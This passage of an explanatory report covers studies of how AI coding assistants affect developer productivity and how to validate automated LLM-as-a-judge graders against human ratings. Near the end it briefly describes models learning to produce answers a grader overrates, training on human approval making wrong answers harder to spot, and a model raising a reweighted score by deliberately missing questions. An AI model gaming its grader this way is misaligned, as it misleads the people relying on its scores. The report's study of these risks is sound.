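*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also measured what users thought of the models. In the study, 243 programmers, most of them students, had 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Each programmer had either no AI help or one of seven models, which either answered in a chat window or suggested code as the programmer typed. The table combines the chat and autocomplete versions of each model and lists the models from lowest to highest benchmark scores.

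| Model | Time per task, compared with 400 seconds without AI | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Helpfulness rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds longer | 9% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds shorter | 5% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds shorter | 15% | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o (chat only) | 60 seconds shorter | – | 6.9 |

People worked faster with models that had higher benchmark scores, but only up to a point. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and its users finished tasks 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4o's users were no faster than GPT-3.5's. But the study had about 25 to 35 people per model, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. No model clearly increased the number of tasks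 people completed.

The kind of task also seemed to matter. With AI help, people spent 26.3% less time manipulating data and 17.1% less time editing existing code, but 11.4% more time on algorithmic problems. The algorithmic problems came from HumanEval, so a model's HumanEval score measured its ability on the kind of problem where it helped people least.

Users' ratings of the models did not match the time they saved. CodeLlama-34b saved about as much time as GPT-4o but got the lowest rating. Its chat answers took about 10 seconds, twice as long as those of GPT-3.5 or the smaller CodeLlama, and users complained that its autocomplete suggestions ignored their existing code. The mismatch comes largely from this one model, so it is weak evidence that programmers' preferences are generally a poor guide to productivity. But it shows that delays and irrelevant suggestions can make people dislike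 a tool that saves them time.

Mozannar and colleagues found that what people did after accepting a suggestion was a better signal. Accepted code from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 was more likely than code from CodeLlama-7b to remain unchanged up to a minute later, which matches the results for speed.

### Developers who felt faster but were slower

People can also believe that a tool saves them time when it slows them down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied 16 developers working on their own projects between February and June 2025. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

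The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it, with a plausible range from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers still estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings of 38% to 39%.

The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they weren't bad at judging time in general. But nobody does the same task twice under the same conditions, so the developers, like any user who says that a model saves time, could only guess how long a task would have taken without AI.

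Screen recordings showed that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects well, with an average of five years' experience on them, and the projects typically had more than a million lines of code. AI might well have helped a newcomer or someone starting a small project.

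Some developers said that working with AI took less effort. That could be a good reason to prefer it even if it is slower. The lower effort may also have made the work feel faster than it was.

### What newer coding tools have changed

AI probably no longer causes the slowdown found in METR's first trial. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less, though both results could be due to chance.

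METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for that reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. For example, suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%, but if the developer withholds half of the tasks where AI helps, the measured saving falls to about 17%.

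People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. One reason for the difference may be that people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as building an interactive display of their data.

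Even the lower estimates may be too high. Seven people each gave two or more estimates of at least a tenfold increase in value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also overrepresent enthusiasts.

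Records of completed work also suggest a real speedup, but don't give a precise figure. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that seven staff members completed tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster with Claude Code, and treats this as a rough upper limit on their overall gain. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, Kwa (2026) inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, but others at METR disagree with him.

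Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an engineer without AI would need to reproduce changes to OpenAI's Codex software. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's changes represented more than 24 hours of such work.

Developers who say that AI makes them faster are therefore more likely to be right than they were in early 2025, but no one has yet reliably measured how much they overestimate the benefit.

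### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough to use

A coding agent saves less time if someone has to repair its work. The SWE-bench Verified benchmark contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects and marks a fix as correct if it passes a set of tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The fixes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both 2025).

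The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted in the past, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%. If maintainers would accept a model's fixes for 34% of the problems, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The models' scores from maintainers averaged 35 percentage points below their scores from the automated tests before this adjustment, and still 24 points below after it.

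Some rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the problem. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had similar test results, passing on 61 and 63 of the study's 95 problems, but GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in one respect, because a human developer can usually revise a fix after a review and the models had only one attempt. METR thinks that better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. It didn't test any models released after September 2025, which may write more acceptable code. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

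### How users word their coding requests

Benchmark problems also contain much more information for a coding agent than users' requests normally do. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared the problems in SWE-bench Verified and a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, with the opening requests from 718 real coding sessions. In 88% of the real requests, the user only stated the problem or added minor details such as a link. Just 7% of the benchmark problems were that sparse. Most users also wrote casually, while 94% of the benchmark problems were formal.

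To measure the effect, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 381 benchmark problems in the style of real requests, without changing the tests or the code to be fixed. They then ran seven models from 2025 and 2026 on both versions.

| Model | Original wording | Realistic wording |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% |
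| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% |

Every model solved fewer problems with realistic wording, with an average drop of 6.4 percentage points. The ranking changed only slightly, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two rankings. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, but it led Qwen3.7 Plus by only half a point. The change in ranking matters more to someone paying for the models, because MiMo cost about 6.5 cents per task and Qwen about 16 cents.

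Casual wording alone had no consistent effect, so the drop came mainly from missing information. In a further test of four models on bug fixes, leaving out a description of the correct behavior lowered the success rate by 8 points. Leaving out the steps for reproducing the bug and details of the user's system made no clear difference. For new features, the most useful detail was why the user wanted them. Kim and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask for such information before starting work.

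The drop may overstate how much worse the agents would serve real users. The tests still check for the behaviour described in the original problem, so an agent given a vague request could write a fix the user would accept and still fail. Real users can also correct the agent in their next message, but the models in this study received only one message. The study didn't include the strongest models available at the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which may be better at inferring what a brief request leaves out.

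## How to validate and correct an automated evaluation

Researchers found these mismatches by collecting evidence from people alongside the automated scores. A product team can do the same before relying on a grader, often with a few hundred human ratings. The evidence it should collect depends on how it will use the scores.

### The decision, the users and the sample

A grader that overrates two versions of an assistant equally is good enough for choosing between them, but not for reporting a satisfaction rate or finding bad answers to fix. The team also has to decide whose opinions count, which might be those of customers or of the staff who handle their complaints.

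The test requests should be a random sample of what those users ask, in their own words and with any earlier messages. But a random sample contains few rare requests. If refund disputes make up 5% of traffic, 400 random requests will include only about 20 of them. The team can add 80 more disputes, but then it has to weight each kind of request by its share of traffic when it averages the results. Suppose the assistant satisfies 80% of ordinary customers and 40% of those with disputes. Its true satisfaction rate is 78%, but a simple average over the enlarged sample gives 72%.

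Several people should rate each answer, partly because individual raters make mistakes. If three raters each misjudge one answer in five, and their errors are independent, their majority verdict is wrong on about one in ten. A majority vote doesn't correct mistakes that all the raters share, so raters need the information a user would eventually get, such as whether a flight was really rebooked. Multiple ratings also show how often people agree with each other, which the team can compare with how often the automated grader agrees with people.

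If the team chooses among several judge prompts, it should set aside some of the rated answers to test the one it picks, because the winning prompt's score on the answers used to choose it tends to be too high (the winner's curse).

### Marks against a rubric or choices between answers

The ratings can be marks against a rubric or choices between two answers. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods using 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a client interview. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels of quality, following instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including depth and precision. For each task, a lawyer either marked one answer from each level against an expert-written rubric or compared the three answers in pairs.

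In the comparisons, the lawyers chose the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time. That answer got the better rubric mark only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, which is barely above the 50% expected by chance. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for a rubric. Single choices were still unreliable, but there were about 17 for each pair of levels on each task. Pooling them gave an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for pooled rubric marks. When answers from different levels were compared on a single criterion, they got the same rubric mark about three-quarters of the time.

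Length explains much of the advantage. The higher-quality answers tended to be longer, so Yang and colleagues regenerated the lower-quality ones to make them the longer ones and had lawyers judge 300 such pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that part, the lawyers would have picked the better answer about 56% of the time, close to the rubrics' figure. Some of the length effect may be legitimate, because a good legal answer often has to cover more exceptions. The quality levels are also an uncertain standard, since telling a model to be excellent doesn't guarantee a better answer. GPT-5.4 preferred the "excellent" answers to the "good" ones in only 69 of 100 trials.

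Comparisons are therefore promising for choosing between versions, as long as the team checks the effect of answer length, while a rubric is more useful for finding out what to fix. All eight model graders that Yang and colleagues tested also did better with comparisons. When GPT-5.4 used the rubric, it gave better answers more points but also deducted more from them, and its ranking improved substantially when the researchers ignored the deductions. A team using a similar rubric should look at points and deductions separately.

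### When more than one rating is reasonable

A rater who has to label a sarcastic reply "toxic" or "not toxic" may find both labels reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It differs from disagreement between raters because it can occur with only one rater. Most validation studies force each rater to choose one label and treat the most common choice as correct, which discards the other reasonable label.

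Forcing people to choose one label for each reply can lead a team to select the wrong judge. Suppose a company wants to block any reply that people could reasonably call toxic. Of 100 replies, 20 are clearly toxic, 50 are clearly harmless and 30 could be either. When forced to choose, people label the 30 ambiguous replies "not toxic".

Judge A classifies the 30 ambiguous replies as clearly "not toxic", so it agrees with people on all 100 replies. Judge B treats either label as reasonable for the ambiguous replies but outputs "toxic" when it must choose one, so it agrees on only 70. The company would pick judge A, which would let through all 30 ambiguous replies. If the company had instead asked people and judges to select every label they considered reasonable, judge B would have agreed with people on all 100 replies and judge A on only 70.

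Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that a judge selected through forced-choice validation could perform as much as 31% worse than one selected with these fuller ratings. As a judge of summary fluency, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one forced-choice measure, but choosing it added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

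The size of the effect for real raters is less certain because the existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers simulated which other labels people would have accepted. They varied the chance that someone who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. When this chance was below about 20% to 30%, the best forced-choice measure did almost as well as the fuller ratings. That measure compared the distribution of people's choices across the labels with the judge's, instead of using only the most common label.

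The simplest remedy is to write instructions that settle the ambiguous cases, or to add a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie". If that isn't possible, the team can ask raters to select every reasonable label. This takes more effort, but a team that already has forced-choice ratings can keep them. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of rating on 100 items was enough to correct the remaining forced-choice ratings almost fully. The correction assumes that raters choose among the labels they find acceptable in the same way on every item in a task, which may not be true.

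### Can the judge stand in for another person?

Once the team has human ratings, it needs to decide how much agreement is enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that compares the judge with individual people. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the judge and that annotator match the other annotators on each item. Suppose that on 100 items, the judge matches them better on 15, the annotator matches them better on 20, and the two tie on 65. If ties count for both, the judge is at least as good on 80 items and the annotator on 85, a gap of 5 percentage points. With only 100 items, the true gap could plausibly be almost 15 points.

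The judge beats the annotator if the gap is clearly smaller than an allowance for the cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues used 10 points for crowd workers, 15 for trained annotators and 20 for experts. The same results in the example would therefore let the judge beat an expert but not a crowd worker. A larger allowance for experts makes sense if it represents money saved, but a hospital replacing doctors' ratings might want a stricter standard. The judge passes overall if it beats at least half of the annotators, after a correction for testing against several people.

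Six models from 2024 took the test on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. Passing on one criterion did not guarantee passing on another. For example, all the models that could process images passed on the colours of skin lesions but struggled with the lesions' shapes.

None of the six judges passed on MT-Bench, although Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people there about as often as people agreed with each other. In the version Calderon and colleagues used, each item had only two human ratings on average, so leaving one person out usually left just one other to compare with. This makes the comparison noisy, and because a judge needs clear evidence to pass, it can fail without being worse than the annotators.

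The original test also requires the same people to rate all the items, which is impractical when thousands of users each cast a few votes. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement. Their version repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human ratings each, then replaces one rating per item with the judge's. It measures agreement within each panel with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two raters. If *R*ₕ is the agreement of the all-human panel and *R*ₘ that of the mixed panel, the judge passes if

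$$R_m > R_h - 0.1\,(1 - R_h)$$

in at least 95% of the draws. With human agreement of 0.60, for example, the judge may lower it by up to 0.04. On a set of summaries with that level of human agreement, adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.65, while adding Llama 3.1 8B lowered it to 0.28.

Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations. The number rose to 95 when each judge used its best prompt, though this is probably slightly too high because the prompts were chosen on the same items. About 100 items were often enough. Omar and colleagues also checked the test on photographs with known labels. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

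The test is least informative when people barely agree. The permitted loss grows as human agreement falls, and in simulations a judge answering at random began to pass once agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs, such as images and speech, were below that level. Passing the test on these datasets may mean only that the judge is as unpredictable as another person.

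### Agreement with a reference answer

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested the narrower skill of comparing an answer with a correct reference answer. Three people and 54 models marked 1,994 answers as full matches, partial matches or failures.

A judge first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the people's average mark, and 36 did. But a judge that marks every answer too low can still have a perfect correlation, so Han and colleagues then compared the judge's kappa with the people's:

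$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *κ* is the judge's average kappa with the three people, *μ* is the average kappa between the people, and *σ* is the spread of those kappas. Twenty-seven judges passed. The researchers called the 23 with *z* between −1 and 1 "human-like" and the four with higher values "super-consistent".

The standard depends heavily on which three people take part, and it is easier to meet when agreement varies more from pair to pair. If the pairwise kappas are 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, a judge with 0.785 fails. If they are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, a judge with 0.72 passes, although the average is still 0.80.

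Passing is also weak evidence of how well a judge will do without a reference answer. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest *z* of all 54 models, but it had the lowest kappa of the 21 judges that *Reliability without Validity* tested on JudgeBench, where judges had to recognise the correct answer themselves. *Judge's Verdict* is a good guide to choosing a judge that will check answers against a company's own documents, but not one that will predict which answer users will like.

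### A minimum protocol

*Reliability without Validity* proposes a Minimum Viable Validation Protocol with five steps:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or a similar measure, and treat it as more important than raw agreement.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders and measure position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times on the same items, with randomness set to zero and without reusing stored answers.
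4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one labelled for preference and one for correctness.
5. If its consistency is above 0.95, confirm that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

The protocol is cheap because it can use public benchmarks, and it would catch a judge that consistently favours one position. But it sets no minimum kappa, so a team still has to decide how much agreement is good enough. A position bias just under 0.10 is substantial, since it means the judge chooses the answer in one position almost 60% of the time. The protocol doesn't test for self-preference or the effect of padding, and the benchmarks may be very different from the team's own requests. It works best as a first filter, before the team pays for human ratings to test the remaining judges.

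### Correcting the average with human ratings

A judge that fails these tests may still be useful if the team only needs an average. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method introduced in 2023, combines many automated verdicts with a smaller number of human ones. The team measures the grader's error where it has both and subtracts that error from the grader's overall average:

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{f}_N + (\bar{y}_n - \bar{f}_n)$$

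*f̄_N* is the grader's pass rate on the large set. The other two terms are the pass rates from people (*ȳ*) and from the grader (*f̄*) on the *n* answers that both have rated.

Suppose a grader passes 72% of 10,000 answers. On a separate set of 400 answers, the grader passes 70% and people pass 62%. The corrected estimate for the 10,000 answers is 72 + (62 − 70), or 64%. This is higher than 62% because the grader passed a smaller share of the 400 answers than of the 10,000, which suggests that the 400 were slightly worse.

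The margin of error depends on how the grader and the people disagree on the 400 answers:

| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 56% | 14% |
| Grader fails | 6% | 24% |

Subtracting the grader's verdict from the people's gives −1 for 14% of the answers, +1 for 6% and 0 for the remaining 80%. The average of these differences is −0.08 and the average of their squares is 0.20, so their variance is 0.20 − 0.08² = 0.1936. The grader's verdicts on the large set have a variance of 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016. The 95% margin is therefore

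$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1936}{400} + \frac{0.2016}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.044$$

or 4.4 percentage points. With the human ratings alone, it would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{400}} \approx 0.048$$

or 4.8 points. To reach 4.4 points without the grader, the team would need about 467 human ratings instead of 400. The 10,000 automated verdicts have saved it only 67 ratings, although the grader agrees with people 80% of the time. Grading more answers would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would only reduce the margin to 4.3 points. If agreement fell to about 77%, this form of the correction would save nothing.

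The team can improve the estimate by giving the grader less weight, adding only a fraction of the two-point difference between the grader's pass rates on the two sets to the people's 62%. In this example the best fraction is about 0.58, which gives an estimate of 63.2% with a margin of 4.0 points, about as precise as 580 human ratings alone. A more accurate grader would help much more. Suppose the grader and people agreed on 95% of the answers, only the grader passed another 4%, and only people passed the remaining 1%. Even the simple correction would then make an estimate from 400 human ratings about as precise as one from 1,600 human ratings alone.

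Comparing two versions takes more data than evaluating one. If the team estimates each version's pass rate separately with a margin of 4.4 points, the margin on the difference is about 6.2 points, so the team could easily miss a three-point improvement. Collecting ratings for both versions on the same requests usually narrows the margin. The team can't measure the grader's error on one version and apply it to the other, because the grader may overrate the two versions by different amounts.

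The correction also requires the 400 answers to be a random sample of the same kind of answers as the 10,000. It brings the average score closer to what the raters would have given, including any mistakes they share. It doesn't establish predictive validity, so a team that wants more users to return still has to compare its scores with experimental results, as Meta did in its audit.

### The limit on savings

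Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of trustworthy labels needed by more than half.

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge grades 90% of the model's answers correctly. The judge is most informative if all its errors are good answers marked as wrong. It then rejects 20% of the answers, and half of those are wrong. When automated verdicts are plentiful, the share of labels a team can save is the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Here that is about 0.44, so the team would still need 56 labels for every 100 it would need without the judge. If the judge's errors were evenly split between good and bad answers, the team would need 80. When the judge and the model are equally accurate, as here, the maximum saving approaches half only as their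 accuracy approaches 100%.

The theorem's limit doesn't apply to the earlier example, because the grader judged 80% of the answers correctly and only 62% were good. The saving was still small, at 14% to 31% depending on the weight given to the grader. The limit matters most for the strongest new models, since a team may have no judge more accurate than those models.

### Reweighting benchmark questions

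A team can also try to correct a benchmark by changing how much each question counts. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, call their method BenchAlign. It starts with many models' results on each question and a ranking of the models by preference. A model's new score is the weighted sum of its results, and a program adjusts the weights to reduce

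$$\sum_{i \text{ preferred to } j} \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right)$$

where *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the two models' scores. The penalty is large when the less preferred model scores higher. If preferred models tend to get a certain question right and others get it wrong, that question gains weight.

The researchers used 4,364 models and about 21,000 questions from five benchmarks. They learned the weights from smaller models and tested them on larger ones. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, the ordinary average agreed with one measure of helpfulness on the order of 54% of pairs, and the reweighted score agreed on 78%. With a different measure of helpfulness, the reweighted score agreed on only 62%, the same as the single benchmark task that best matched the measure. Reweighting is less effective when the questions have little to do with the preference, and mathematics questions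 can't measure tone however they are weighted.

Reward models, not people, supplied the preferences for these models by scoring their answers to a separate benchmark. The study therefore shows that reweighting can predict a reward model's ranking, but not how well it would predict users' choices.

The amount of data is another obstacle. Without knowing which data would be most useful, Gutierrez and colleagues needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. They could often match the full results with 20 or fewer models, but they found those models by trying many groups and had no reliable way to choose them in advance. Reducing the number of questions was easier, since existing methods for shortening benchmarks cut it to 1,500 with almost no loss.

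Reweighting also creates a risk if developers later train on the new score, because the formula allows negative weights and a model could raise its score by getting some questions wrong. A team could prevent this by requiring the weights to be zero or higher, though the score might then match preferences less closely.

### When to validate again

A validation result applies only to the models, users and judge in the sample. A new model family is a common reason to repeat the validation. In the example above, the grader passed 8 percentage points more answers than people did. If it overrates a new family by 15 points, subtracting 8 still leaves the pass rate 7 points too high.

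The judge can also change. *Reliability without Validity* warns that companies sometimes update hosted models without notice. A team can easily detect this by periodically rerunning the judge on a fixed set of answers, because any consistent change in the verdicts must come from the judge. But checking whether the judge handles a new model's answers well still requires new human ratings.

A new user group needs its own check, even if the model and judge stay the same. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of raters with different views, and a judge that agreed with the larger group usually passed the test. A company entering a new country should therefore run the test on ratings from users there, with at least three ratings per item.

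The strongest reason to validate a grader again is that a model has been trained on its scores, because the model may learn to produce the answers that the grader overrates. Suppose training raises the grader's pass rate from 72% to 85%. The old correction lowers these figures to 64% and 77%, an apparent gain of 13 points. If people still pass only 64% of the answers, the whole gain is error that the old correction misses. Raters may also need more time than before, since Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval made wrong answers harder for people to spot.

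The size of the new sample limits how small a change in the grader's bias it can detect. With 100 answers and as much disagreement as in the example, the margin of error on the bias is about 8.6 points. A sample of that size can detect a rise in bias from 8 points to 21, but not from 8 to 12.
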